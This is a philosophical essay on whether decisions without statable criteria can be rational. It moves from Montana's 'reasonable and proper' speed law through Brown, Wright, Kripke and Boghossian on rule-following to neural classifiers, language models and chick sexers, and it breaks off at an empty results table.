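# Can a decision be rational if its criteria cannot be stated? From human judgement to automated decisions

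## What it means for a decision to lack criteria

People often decide by standards they cannot put into words, and machines do too, in a different way. A teacher may give an essay a B without being able to say what would have made it an A. A bank's software may turn down a loan based on several thousand numbers. Philosophers have long asked whether such decisions can be rational, meaning roughly that they rest on good enough grounds, or whether rationality requires a test that a person could state and check. Lawyers and computer scientists now ask the same question because organisations use software to make many decisions about jobs, credit and medical care.

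One section of Montana's traffic law in the 1990s contained both kinds of decision. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), the speed limit at night was 55 miles per hour outside towns, or 65 on finished stretches of interstate highway. The legislature defined night as the hours from half an hour after sunset to half an hour before sunrise. By day, the open road had no general numerical limit. Drivers had to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper", taking into account the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's width, slope and surface, and the view ahead.

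In March 1996 a Montana patrol officer, Kenneth Breidenbach, followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new sports car for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and then ticketed him. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly, with occasional frost heaves. Breidenbach thought 85 was too fast for it but offered no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable, and the state's Attorney General could not name one when the judges pressed him. The legislature had listed the relevant factors without weighting them, and about 190 officers were patrolling Montana's roads with no guidelines on what speed was too fast. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), four of the Montana Supreme Court's seven judges struck down the daytime speed rule. They held that drivers could not know in advance what the law forbade and that officers were free to enforce it as they personally saw fit.

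The dissenters thought the rule was clear enough. Chief Justice Turnage observed that Montanans had apparently understood it for 43 years, and Justice Regnier found 85 miles per hour plainly unreasonable on that road. He may well have been right, but a person can be quite sure that 85 is too fast for a stretch of road without knowing whether 70 is too. The majority objected to punishing people on the basis of that kind of certainty.

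### The terms

A *rule*, as used here, is any general way of getting from the facts of a case to a verdict, whether or not anyone has written it down. "No faster than 55 at night" and "no faster than is reasonable" are both rules. A *criterion* is a condition, stated independently of the verdict, that settles how a rule applies when it is met. Driving faster than 55 is a criterion for breaking the night limit, and two officers can check it with a radar gun even if they disagree about what counts as safe driving. "Reasonable and proper" supplies no criterion, because whether the speed is reasonable is what the officer has to decide.

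Breidenbach did have reasons, though. The hills and the frost heaves counted in favour of the ticket. A consideration that counts in favour of a decision is a *supporting reason*, and even a strong one may not settle the decision. The *operative reason* is the consideration that actually led to the decision, which can be a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which calls the two "normative" and "motivating" reasons, gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a sugar tax. One supporting reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. If she is corrupt, her operative reason may be that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

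The minister at least knows why she acted. Suppose a traffic officer stops red sports cars at speeds he would allow in a grey saloon, and has never noticed that he does this. Colour is a *hidden variable* here, a factor that affects a decision without anyone noticing or stating it, and that may have no bearing on whether the decision is correct. If someone asks the officer why he stopped a particular car, he will sincerely cite the curves in the road.

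*Justification* is what makes it right to accept a belief or decision, whether or not it turns out correct. The philosopher Harold Brown, in *Judgment and Reason* (1994), gives the example of the ancient astronomers who rejected Aristarchus's proposal that the earth travels round the sun. They were wrong but rational, given the evidence they had. *Reliability* is the share of a process's outputs that are correct in a stated range of circumstances. A forager who sorts 97 mushrooms out of 100 correctly in her home woods is 97 per cent reliable there, but that figure may not apply two hundred miles south. Reiner, in *The Rationality of Authority* (1994), noted that people who have a skill they can't spell out usually have only a rough idea of where it stops working. Reliabilists in the theory of knowledge hold that a good enough record can itself justify a belief, but these definitions leave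 that open.

### Three ways to lack a criterion

Sometimes a criterion is missing only because nobody has worked it out. The Montana Supreme Court remarked that highway engineers already calculate how far a driver can see and how far a car needs to stop, and put up signs accordingly. A legislature could turn this into a criterion by defining a speed as too high wherever the driver could not stop within the distance they can see. Breidenbach came close to stating this criterion when he testified that at 85 Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill.

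Unstated criteria are hard to get out of people. Some decades ago, programmers built expert systems by trying to write down the reasoning that people used. The approach failed for many reasons. One, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, is that people cannot always explain how they reason. Developers then turned to collecting examples that people had already labelled, such as graded essays, and letting a learning algorithm discover how to predict the labels. The algorithm may not use the criteria that people used. For example, a program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary can reproduce teachers' grades fairly well without assessing whether an essay makes sense.

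In programs of this kind, the criterion can be written down and still be beyond anyone's understanding. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. In training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly when the two differ. The result is an exact formula, which anyone with the file and a computer can apply. Yet nobody can learn why the bank refused this applicant by reading through millions of weights. A system is *opaque* when nobody can trace its outputs to grounds that a person can understand, even if its code and numbers are public. The formula also determines only what the network outputs for an X-ray, and that output can be wrong about whether the patient is ill. Networks can score well by relying on misleading cues.

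More research might have given Montana its formula for speed, but in other cases there may be no independent criterion to find. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato and calls it red does not seem to use a test for redness that they could apply without already being able to see that things are red. This is a *basic judgement*, one that applies a rule or concept with no independent criterion to reason from. The philosopher Crispin Wright has asked what could make such a judgement rational.

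A listener often cannot tell which of these situations applies. The teacher who cannot explain the B may be using a criterion that a patient interviewer could draw out of her, or a pattern too intricate to be useful to anyone, or there may be nothing further behind the grade.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

The Montana judges worried about arbitrary enforcement, and "arbitrary" can mean several things. Someone may decide for no reason, like an officer who flips a coin to choose which car to stop, or for a reason unrelated to the decision's purpose. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. This method is perfectly consistent but still arbitrary, because sneaker colour doesn't affect who wins races.

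In a milder sense, a decision is arbitrary when another outcome was equally well supported. A shopper choosing between two identical tins has to take one, and nobody would call that irrational. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes four ways people respond when the reasons they know of don't single out an option: they pick, randomise, defer or judge. He allows that each may be appropriate.

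Stated criteria can be arbitrary in this milder sense too. It would be hard to argue that 55 was a better night limit than 54 or 56, but the legislature had to choose some number, and it told everybody which one it chose. By day, each of the 190 officers in effect chose his or her own limit. If two officers treated identical drivers differently, the reason might have been whim or a hidden variable, but each might equally have drawn a defensible line in a slightly different place, so the inconsistency would not show that either had judged badly. Drivers had grounds for complaint either way, since they could not plan around a limit that varied by officer.

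### Brown's regress argument

One response to these worries is that a decision is rational only if a rule makes it so. Brown calls this the classical model of rationality and attacks it in his book *Rationality* (1988). As he describes it, a conclusion is rational only if it would be rational for everyone with the same evidence, follows necessarily from that evidence, and rests on the appropriate rules. *Rationality And Judgment* (Siegel, 2002) illustrates the role of rules. Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, and the Netherlands is in Europe. Given the rule that whatever lies inside a place also lies inside any larger place containing it, it is rational to conclude that Amsterdam is in Europe. The model is attractive because the thinker's own judgement plays no part, so anyone can check the result.

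Brown's objection is that the model cannot meet its own standard. His argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a decision is rational only if an appropriate rule yields it from acceptable starting information.
2. Somebody then has to settle which information to start from and which rule to use. If they settle this arbitrarily, the decision is arbitrary as well.
3. To choose the rule rationally they need a further rule, for choosing among rules. That one will have rivals too, so they need another to choose among those, and so on.
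4. People can misapply even the right rule. To apply it rationally they need a rule for applying it, which they can also misapply.
5. So they never finish, or they stop somewhere arbitrary, or they stop at something self-evident that needs no support.

This problem arises quickly with the stopping-distance formula. Officials would have to decide to use it rather than, say, a limit based on past accidents. An officer would have to decide whether a road with occasional frost heaves counts as a good surface. A second formula might settle that, but someone would then have to apply that formula too. No such rule could determine how Montana should trade safety against travelling time, because people justify such rules by how well they serve a goal already chosen.

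Defenders of the classical model have traditionally stopped the regress at something self-evident. Brown replies that human beings have no infallible faculty for recognising truths or correct rules, and that logicians still dispute some of the basics of logic. Reiner points out that Michael Polanyi, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle had noticed before Brown that reducing judgement to rule-following leads to a regress. The argument seems sound. It establishes that if anyone is ever rational, they must at some point proceed correctly without consulting a rule that tells them how, but it does not by itself establish that anyone is rational. People stop the regress every day, but Brown grants that, for all the argument shows, they may be relying on groundless convention when they do.

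### Trained judgement, and what underlies the rules

Brown's alternative is judgement, by which he means the ability to weigh up a situation and its evidence and reach a reasonable decision without following rules. He treats it as a skill, like riding a bicycle, that people learn from demonstration and practice. Some become much better at it than others, and even the best make mistakes. Logic teachers never give students a rule for when to abandon a line of proof and look for a counterexample, but after enough exercises the students no longer decide this at random. Judgement in this sense requires expertise in the field and knowledge of the case, so having an opinion is not enough. Brown argues that judgement stops the regress at a point that is fallible and open to challenge but not arbitrary, because an experienced doctor's diagnosis deserves further consideration, unlike one drawn from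 a hat.

Because individuals overlook things and grow fond of their own ideas, Brown adds that they must submit their judgements to others with the relevant expertise and take the criticism seriously. He considers agreement neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. In the book he claimed that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could exercise judgement but could not be rational. Paul Healy, in *Rationality, Judgment, and Critical Inquiry* (1993), objected that someone working alone on the best available evidence is surely rational, and that the beliefs need only be testable by others in principle. Brown then withdrew the claim as an overstatement but maintained that Crusoe lacks something that would make his judgements more reliable.

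Healy's main objection, by contrast, is that Brown conceded too much to rules. Brown had argued that judgement is needed where rules run out, and that tasks such as balancing a chequebook need only arithmetic. But Brown's argument applies to those tasks too, since someone has to see that these are the right sums to do and that they have done them correctly. According to Healy, rule-following requires judgement at every step, and we overlook this only because the tasks are familiar. Brown largely accepted this, with the reservation that people need not exercise the judgement themselves each time they add up a column. They may be relying on habit, or on a procedure that others assessed long ago. That seems a sensible amendment, and it is compatible with Healy's point. Even Montana's night speed limit needed officers who could tell when not to trust a radar reading. A stated criterion reduces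 how much a decision depends on judgement, sometimes enormously, but no decision could have stated criteria for every judgement it involves.

Reiner objected that whatever a finite creature does must conform to some rule, however complicated, so one could ask which rules judgement conforms to and whether better ones exist, rather than treat it as a black box. Brown's book had already given part of an answer by distinguishing conforming to a rule from following it, which requires awareness of the rule. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity but does not follow it. In a later paper, Brown added the neural networks of the early 1990s as evidence that a physical system can learn a task without anyone giving it rules for the task. Healy, in *Rationality, Judgment and Rule-Following* (1994), replied that judgement may well conform to rules, and that his own subject had been its role in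 justifying beliefs. The distinction between mechanism and justification is useful because a complete account of how a brain or a computer reached a decision would still leave open whether the decision was justified.

Siegel accepts that people can judge well with no criteria in mind, but he objects that Brown's definition, on which judgement results in reasonable decisions, doesn't help identify bad judgements. He argues that to call a judgement good is to hold that it meets some standard, which must then apply to all relevantly similar cases, and that this reintroduces rules. In his view, rationality needs both rules and judgement. This seems right for the forager, who may be unable to say how she recognises an edible mushroom, although a laboratory can check her basket afterwards. The criterion she cannot state when she decides is available to whoever evaluates the decision. It is less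 clear what Siegel's standard could be where no independent criterion exists at any stage, or where the only check on one expert's judgement is another expert's. Any decision made without stated criteria therefore raises the question of whether it can be rational and, if it can, how anyone could tell.

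## Calling something red: following a rule without a reason to cite

A shopper who calls a tomato red is making a basic judgement. She can get it wrong, for instance under a coloured lamp, so she can use the word "red" correctly or incorrectly. Philosophers say that she follows a rule for the word. In *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, Wright (2007) argued that she follows it without a reason, or at least without the kind of reason that rules usually supply. He was interpreting a few remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* began the modern debate about rules, and he started with a case where the reasons are easy to find before turning to colour.

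### From castling to colour

In chess, a player may sometimes castle, which means moving the king two squares towards a rook and putting the rook on the king's other side. The rules allow this only if neither piece has moved before, the squares between them are empty, and no enemy piece attacks the king or a square it has to cross or land on. A player who wonders whether she may castle can reason like this:

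- Rule: If all those conditions hold, I may castle.
- Premise: They all hold now.
- Conclusion: I may castle now.

Wright calls this the modus ponens model, after the logicians' name for inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". He thinks it fits every case in which someone works out what a rule requires and could cite the working as her reason. The castling rule has criteria, since somebody who had never heard of castling could confirm that the squares between king and rook are empty. The player can still go wrong, for example by forgetting that the rook moved and came back, but that would be a mistake about the game so far, not a misunderstanding of the rule.

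The shopper's reasoning would have to look like this:

- Rule: If a thing is \_\_\_, it is correct to call it "red".
- Premise: This tomato is \_\_\_.
- Conclusion: It is correct to call this tomato "red".

To fill the blank, she needs a condition that she can recognise without first judging that the tomato is red. "Red" fits, but then the premise is the judgement she is trying to support. "Scarlet or crimson" leaves her needing a condition for scarlet and crimson. "The colour of blood" requires her to see that the tomato and the blood have the same colour, and she has no test for that either.

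Physicists can define red light by its wavelength, but shoppers don't measure wavelengths, and people used the word "red" for centuries before anyone could. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) distinguishes properties that are basic for everyone from those that are basic only for ordinary people, who have no definition of them, while experts do. But the experts' definitions contain other terms, and unless the definitions go on for ever, experts must apply some of those terms without a definition. For example, a physicist reading a spectrometer still has to see that the display shows a 7.

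Wright therefore concludes that all rule-following involves basic judgements. Castling does too, since the player has to see that a square is empty. Brown used a regress argument to reach a similar conclusion, asking which rule tells people how to apply a rule. Wright asks which concept people rely on when they apply a concept, and they cannot always rely on a further one.

One could object that the shopper may have had a wordless concept of red before she learned any English, and that she uses it to fill the blank. The rule would then merely connect that concept with a word. Wittgenstein found this picture in Augustine, who described a child learning to talk as if she were a foreigner who could already think and lacked only the local vocabulary. Wittgenstein rejected it because he held that having a concept like red largely consists in being able to use the word. Wright admits, with some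 regret, that many philosophers of mind no longer feel bound to agree. But he adds in a footnote that the wordless concept wouldn't help for long, because the child would have to apply it to the tomato too, with no further concept to guide her. This reply seems stronger than the appeal to Wittgenstein's view of language, and it leaves open only whether applying a wordless concept counts as following a rule.

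### Blindness and input-rationality

"I obey the rule blindly", Wittgenstein wrote. Wright takes this to mean that people apply basic rules without a prior reason, not just that they apply them instantly and without noticing any reasoning. A strong chess player can make a clever move in an instant and give her reasons afterwards, and a sighted person makes many instant judgements about the room around her. A blind man crossing unfamiliar ground takes each step with no prior information about what lies ahead. Basic judgements resemble his steps only in lacking this prior information, since people make them quickly and with complete confidence. No earlier judgement gives the shopper a reason for saying "red". In Wright's view, she does know the rule for the word, but her knowledge is simply her ability to use the word properly, not something separate that guides her use as the castling rule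 guides a legal move.

Wright doesn't infer that the shopper is irrational. Other people can assess what she says as correct or incorrect, and as careful or careless, and she is willing to accept correction. Her judgement can also be a reason for something else, such as buying the tomato. But all of this concerns the judgement's setting and consequences. The player's conclusion about castling also has what Wright calls *input-rationality*, meaning that she bases it on reasons she already has. Basic judgements seem to lack this. If the shopper carries the tomato to a window and changes her mind, she has treated her first judgement rationally, but she has no more of a prior reason for the second judgement than she had for the first.

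Most people would object that she does have a reason, namely the way the tomato looks. Wright agrees that this is a proper thing to say but doubts that it describes a piece of reasoning. The reasoning would be that the tomato has a certain look, that people may properly call things with that look "red", and that she may therefore call it "red". This follows the same pattern as the castling example, but she can identify the relevant look only as the look of something red.

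If looks are to be reasons, then, they have to support the judgement directly, without a general rule. John McDowell argues in *Mind and World* (1994) that experience is already conceptual, which would allow looks to do this. When the shopper sees the tomato, it already appears to her *that the tomato is red*, rather than her receiving a raw sensation and then classifying it. She can accept that appearance or, if she suspects the lighting, reject it. Wright thinks that anyone who wants experience to provide reasons for basic judgements is committed to a view like this.

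Wright nonetheless doubts that McDowell's account works. Critics have complained that it seems to deny experience to infants and animals, and that nobody has a principled account of what can appear in this direct way. Perhaps a thing can directly appear to be red, but presumably it cannot directly appear to be a Geiger counter. Wright himself worries about where the content of the experience comes from. The concept red would have to be attached to the tomato before the shopper judges anything, as if concepts could apply themselves, an idea Wittgenstein attacked at length. Wright considers this a serious concern but does not pursue it further. Even if McDowell is right, he has given the shopper a reason but not a criterion. She could not use "It appears to be red" as a test for redness without already having the concept of red, and she would report the same thing under a misleading lamp.

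### Plus and quus

If the shopper is open to correction, there must be something for her to be right or wrong about. She and everyone around her have already called thousands of things red, so the obvious answer is that she is right if she goes on using the word in the same way. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) famously argues that past use doesn't settle what counts as the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument in detail.

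Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that this is a mistake, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different operation, *quus*:

- If x and y are both smaller than 57, then x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

On this hypothesis she should have said 5. The hypothesis is crazy, as Kripke concedes, but it fits every sum she has ever done. She said that 20 plus 30 is 50, for example, and 20 quus 30 is also 50. The sceptic asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, even granting that the arithmetic is correct and her memory is perfect.

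She might say that she once told herself to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot. But she has only counted finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count". She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. This fails for three reasons. People are also disposed to make certain mistakes, which doesn't make those mistakes correct. Nobody is disposed to add numbers so long that they would die before finishing, so the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus only for numbers that long. Finally, a disposition to answer 125 doesn't show that she should answer it.

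The argument also applies to colours. A word could apply to red things until midnight tonight and to green things afterwards. Everything the shopper has said about tomatoes fits that word as well as it fits "red".

Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable". The solution he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf is that we say someone means plus when her answers agree with ours, and we correct her when they don't. Wright thinks agreement can't make an answer correct, since a whole community may share a mistake. He quotes Wittgenstein, who denied that he used people's agreement to establish that two things are the same and said he used no criterion at all.

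The quus argument matters because it applies to any finite record of correct use, however long. Other rules will always fit the record equally well but give different answers in the next case, so the record alone can't show which rule someone is following.

### How people find out that they are wrong

Pettit tries to explain where the possibility of error comes from. He imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow rules and considers, in three stages, what would lead them to start.

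In the first stage, training makes the creatures sensitive to a pattern. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at triangular doors will soon peck at new triangular doors, whatever their colour, and an engineer could build a simple robot that does the same. Pettit credits both with beliefs about particular doors. But neither can think about triangularity as such and try to apply it correctly, which he regards as essential to following a rule.

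Then the creatures begin to act together. To hunt together, each has to know which kind of animal the other is after, so they start to think about kinds as well as individual animals, and to name those kinds. Pettit invents the name "tigroo" for one of them. Even then, whatever strikes one of the creatures as a tigroo is a tigroo as far as she is concerned. If her companion disagrees, they can part without settling the matter.

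Teaching changes this, because the teacher and the learner both assume that they are talking about the same kind of animal. When they disagree, they infer that one of them must have gone wrong, perhaps by standing too far away or having poor eyesight, and they look for the best explanation. Often the easiest way to find it is to ask other people. A colour-blind person can discover her colour-blindness this way, and can then treat "red" as the name of a property that she detects only roughly. The creatures are now following rules in Pettit's sense, because they deliberately try to track something, trying harder improves their chances, and they know that they may still fail.

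People recognise most tomatoes by habit, without much effort. Pettit compares habitual judgement to a cowboy who lets his cattle go where they like and steps in only when one strays. A shopper judging by habit may mistake a red pepper for a tomato, but she will start paying attention when she bites into it.

This account improves on the community solution by treating the majority's verdict as evidence of what is red rather than as the definition of red. Pettit's creatures consult the majority because it is less likely to be colour-blind than one person is. Once they have learned what bad light does, they can discount a judgement made in it without taking a vote, and in principle they could discount a majority's judgement too. If they can't settle a dispute, such as whether an orange-red tomato counts as red, they may decide that the word has no definite application there. The account has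 more trouble with a distortion that affects everyone and that nobody detects. It also doesn't give the shopper a reason from which to infer that the tomato is red, so it is best seen as an addition to Wright's argument. Wright held that basic judgements are open to correction, and Pettit describes how they are corrected.

### Boghossian's calculator

A pocket calculator also answers 125. *Blind Rule-Following* (Boghossian, 2012) gives four conditions for following a rule and claims that a calculator meets only three. Its example is a person whose rule is to answer every email as soon as it arrives.

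| Condition | What it requires of the person |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptance | She has in some way accepted or internalised the rule. |
| Correctness | She acts correctly, relative to that acceptance, if an email arrives and she answers it at once. |
| Explanation | Her acceptance of the rule explains why she answers at once. |
| Rationalization | Her acceptance of the rule makes sense of her answering at once, because the rule is her reason for doing so. |

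Like Brown, Boghossian distinguishes following a rule from conforming to it. Any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules, but nobody follows them all. Conversely, someone can follow the rule of answering emails at once and still overlook an email. Boghossian also imagines a malicious scientist who programs a person's brain so that she conforms to this rule like a zombie. Her brain might then be following the rule, but she would not be, because the rule wouldn't be her reason for answering.

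The calculator is in a similar position. Its engineers programmed it with the rule for addition, which explains why it displays 125. But the rule can't rationalize that answer, because the calculator doesn't act for reasons. Boghossian distinguishes rationalizing from justifying. A gambler who sees a long run of reds at roulette and bets heavily on black, because he thinks black is due, has a rule that makes sense of his bet. The rule is bad, but he meets all four conditions in following it. The calculator will be right far more often than the gambler, but it fails the rationalization condition, which depends on acting for reasons and has little to do with getting the right answer.

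It is harder to say whether the shopper meets the rationalization condition. Boghossian noticed a difficulty even with the email rule. To act on it, the person must notice that an email has arrived and infer that she should answer it. But inferring also means following a rule, roughly "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". If following that rule took another inference, she would need another rule for that inference, and so on without end, so she would never answer anything. Boghossian concludes, as Wright had independently, that people must follow some rules blindly.

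Unlike Wright, Boghossian finds this alarming, because he can't see what blindly accepting a rule would consist in. If it is just a disposition to behave in a certain way, Kripke's objections apply. Besides, accepting the rule should explain why someone has the disposition, and a disposition can't explain itself. Boghossian concludes that we must make sense of rule-following but can't, unless perhaps we treat applying a rule as having no further explanation.

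Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, surveys the replies. Alexander Miller suggests that people move from the rule to the action without inference, through a causal process sustained by custom and training. Reiland is unpersuaded, because the email's arrival seems to *support* the conclusion and not merely trigger it. He prefers to question whether people consult a rule every time they infer something. This looks like the most promising way to stop the regress, but it still wouldn't give the shopper a reason for saying "red".

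The rationalization condition therefore separates the calculator quite clearly from the person with the email rule, but much less clearly from the shopper. Hannah Ginsborg proposes another way to tell people from automata. As Reiland reports her view, people are disposed to respond in certain ways, and they also take each response to be correct given how they have responded before, without needing a reason to think so. Her critics object that a response is still blind if the person simply finds it correct and can't explain why. They are right, but this doesn't defeat her proposal, because it captures something the shopper has and the calculator lacks, a view about whether the response was correct. Someone without such a view could hardly revise a response when shown a mistake.

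### A trained classifier

Suppose engineers train a neural network on thousands of photographs of fruit that people have labelled "red" or "not red". In some ways this classifier resembles the shopper more than the calculator. It learned from examples, as she did, rather than from a definition of red, and nobody can say which features of a photograph it uses.

In other ways the classifier compares poorly with the calculator. The calculator's engineers knew the rule for addition, programmed it in and could check the program against it. The classifier's engineers supplied only examples, so Kripke's question about which rule the examples determine becomes a practical one. If all the red fruit in the photographs happened to be round, "red" and "red and round" would fit the labels equally well. A picture of a red chilli pepper would distinguish these two, but no finite set of test pictures can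 rule out every alternative. The classifier's weights amount to a rule and explain its outputs, but that rule might not be the one for "red". The calculator meets Boghossian's acceptance condition for a rule that its makers can name, but nobody can be as sure that the classifier does.

The fruit-sorting classifier meets the rationalization condition no better than the calculator does. Drawing on Wittgenstein, *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) says the same of all computers, because a computer running a program understands its rule no better than a vending machine does when it accepts coins and delivers a can. This seems right for a classifier that only sorts fruit. Like Pettit's robot, it responds to a pattern and cannot wonder whether it has responded correctly. When it errs, someone else has to notice and retrain it.

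Kripke's argument applies equally to people, and the shopper also learned from finitely many tomatoes. But she has the same kind of eyes and much the same upbringing as the people who taught her, so she is very unlikely to have picked up a wildly different rule, and they would have noticed eventually if she had. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point to this second difference in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Other speakers go on correcting a speaker, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of people's past judgements about particular cases.

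### Language models

Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, are a harder case. A user can give the model a rule in plain English, and the model can apply it, cite it as the reason for its answer, and change the answer when the user points out a mistake. This looks much like what the rationalization condition requires.

Barman and colleagues tested whether models that give correct answers have applied the rule they were given. They gave each model two numbers and an explicit procedure for adding them one digit at a time from the right, carrying as needed, and asked it to write out every step and then the sum. With five-digit numbers, the open model Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 of 100 sums right.

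In another experiment, they asked models to turn a school arithmetic problem into a general formula and then apply that formula to a matching problem with new quantities. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It solved 181 of the 191 matching problems when the quantities were ordinary, but only 90 when the researchers greatly extended the scale of the numbers.

Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully learned to form and apply general rules, but their results establish something narrower. The 24 in 90 shows that a correct sum is poor evidence that a model used the prescribed procedure. It doesn't show that the model used no rule, since a person told to add in an unfamiliar way might well do the sum in her usual way and fill in the steps badly. Mistakes with long numbers don't show that a model isn't trying to add either, because, as Boghossian says,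 people can follow a rule and fail to conform to it. The models were also open ones released in 2024 and 2025, far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Barman and colleagues' philosophical point, that success on any finite test is compatible with more than one rule, would hold even for a model with perfect scores.

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, use a similar argument to claim that proofs from models would never provide properly mathematical justification, even if the models became arbitrarily reliable at mathematics, because mathematicians couldn't be confident that the models had settled on the same concepts as their own. They reject the reply that reliability is enough, with a good example. The Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is prime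 with a smaller chance of error than a long human proof, but mathematicians don't count the result as a proof.

However, their argument may also count against trusting human mathematicians, who cannot rule out, from a finite number of conversations, that a colleague has quus-like concepts. If colleagues still deserve trust, it must be because of what they have in common, such as similar brains and teachers, and this is a matter of degree. Mathematics, unlike colour, also allows formal checking. AI systems now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a separate program checks every step against stated rules. Tanswell and Berg argue that computer checking can't close the gap, but a proof that passes is valid whatever concepts the model had, provided that the checker works. Mathematicians still have to judge, without such a program, whether the formal statement matches what they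 meant.

A more radical argument would make all these tests irrelevant. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge someone, correct them and hold them to account. When people talk to a language model, they do all the correcting and bear all the responsibility. Fenoglio argues that greater capability would make no difference, because the model lacks a position among people rather than an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions might give it such a position.

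*Against Coercion* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that an agent responds to reasons, at least weakly, if it has a mechanism that would, in some alternative situation, recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. Current language models arguably do this already, since they have to keep track of what their users want. By this standard, a model that calls a tomato red and withdraws the claim after learning about a red lamp is responding to a reason, which neither the calculator nor the fruit classifier can do.

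Fenoglio's argument is more convincing about responsibility than about rules. It explains why nobody should blame a language model for a mislabelled tomato, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a reason for changing its answer. Whether it has one depends partly on whether the reason it gives caused the change, and partly on what it means to have a reason. Experiments may not be able to settle the second question. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute over whether these models have human-like capacities or merely match patterns to much older disagreements about language and cognition.

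The case of red doesn't require an answer to that. The shopper has no criterion for "red" and may have no prior reason for using the word, but if that made her judgement irrational, every judgement anyone makes would be irrational, including the chess player's. So the lack of criteria cannot by itself make a judgement irrational. But without a criterion, there has to be another way to tell correct judgements from incorrect ones. The shopper's confidence isn't enough, since she is just as confident under the coloured lamp. Her judgement can be checked mostly by looking at the object in daylight and asking other people what colour they see. The fruit classifier's labels can be checked in the same way, whether or not it has reasons, because anyone with normal colour vision can look at the fruit and see whether the label is right.

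## Chick sexers: experts who are right but cannot say how

Hardly anyone can tell whether a day-old chick is male by looking at it, and for most of the history of poultry farming nobody could. Farmers had to wait about a month for the males' combs to appear. This was expensive for egg producers, because the males ate feed and kept the females away from it. In the late 1920s, people in Japan found a way to tell the sexes apart within hours of hatching. A Japanese delegation demonstrated it to American hatcheries in 1934, and schools for chick sexers opened in Washington State and California the same year.

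The psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe the work in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*. The sexer squeezes out the chick's droppings and presses gently with her thumbs and a forefinger to open the vent under its tail. This exposes a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. She looks at the bead for about half a second, under magnification and a bright lamp, and puts the chick in a tray for males or one for females. She has to be quick because the handling can harm the chick.

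The five professionals interviewed took between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4 per cent at 960 birds an hour. The figures are self-reported, but hatcheries kept careful records and paid by results. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer with 95 per cent accuracy would have owed the hatchery eight dollars for every thousand chicks.

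Sexers are much worse at explaining their decisions. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. One recalled a colleague saying of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Philosophers like to tell a more dramatic version, in which the sexers think they are using their eyes but are really using their noses. *Moral Knowledge, Epistemic Externalism, and Intuitionism* (Star, 2008) recounts this version without vouching for it. It is tempting to say that a sexer who correctly calls a chick male knows that it is male, even if she cannot explain how she decided. If she does, people can know things without being able to state any grounds for them.

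Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge *tacit*. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A standard example is that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. But an observer can sometimes describe what the expert cannot. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita was trying to build a home bread machine but couldn't get it to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, one of its software developers, apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then built a machine that did the same.

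### A minute's instruction

Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to work out the difference between male and female chicks from some pictures in a psychology textbook. Then he read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson at work and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They drew a sketch of this, and Carlson agreed with it. Some of the other sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could explain more than the philosophers' version suggests.

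To find out how much of the skill this difference explained, Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 pictures to 36 students and academics who had no experience with chicks. A poultry journal had published the pictures to illustrate rare and difficult types, which suited the researchers because they needed the professionals to make some mistakes. The participants knew that nine of the chicks were male but got no feedback on their answers. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what to look for. A male's would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would look flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. All 36 then judged the pictures again in a different order. Five professional sexers also judged the pictures.

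| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
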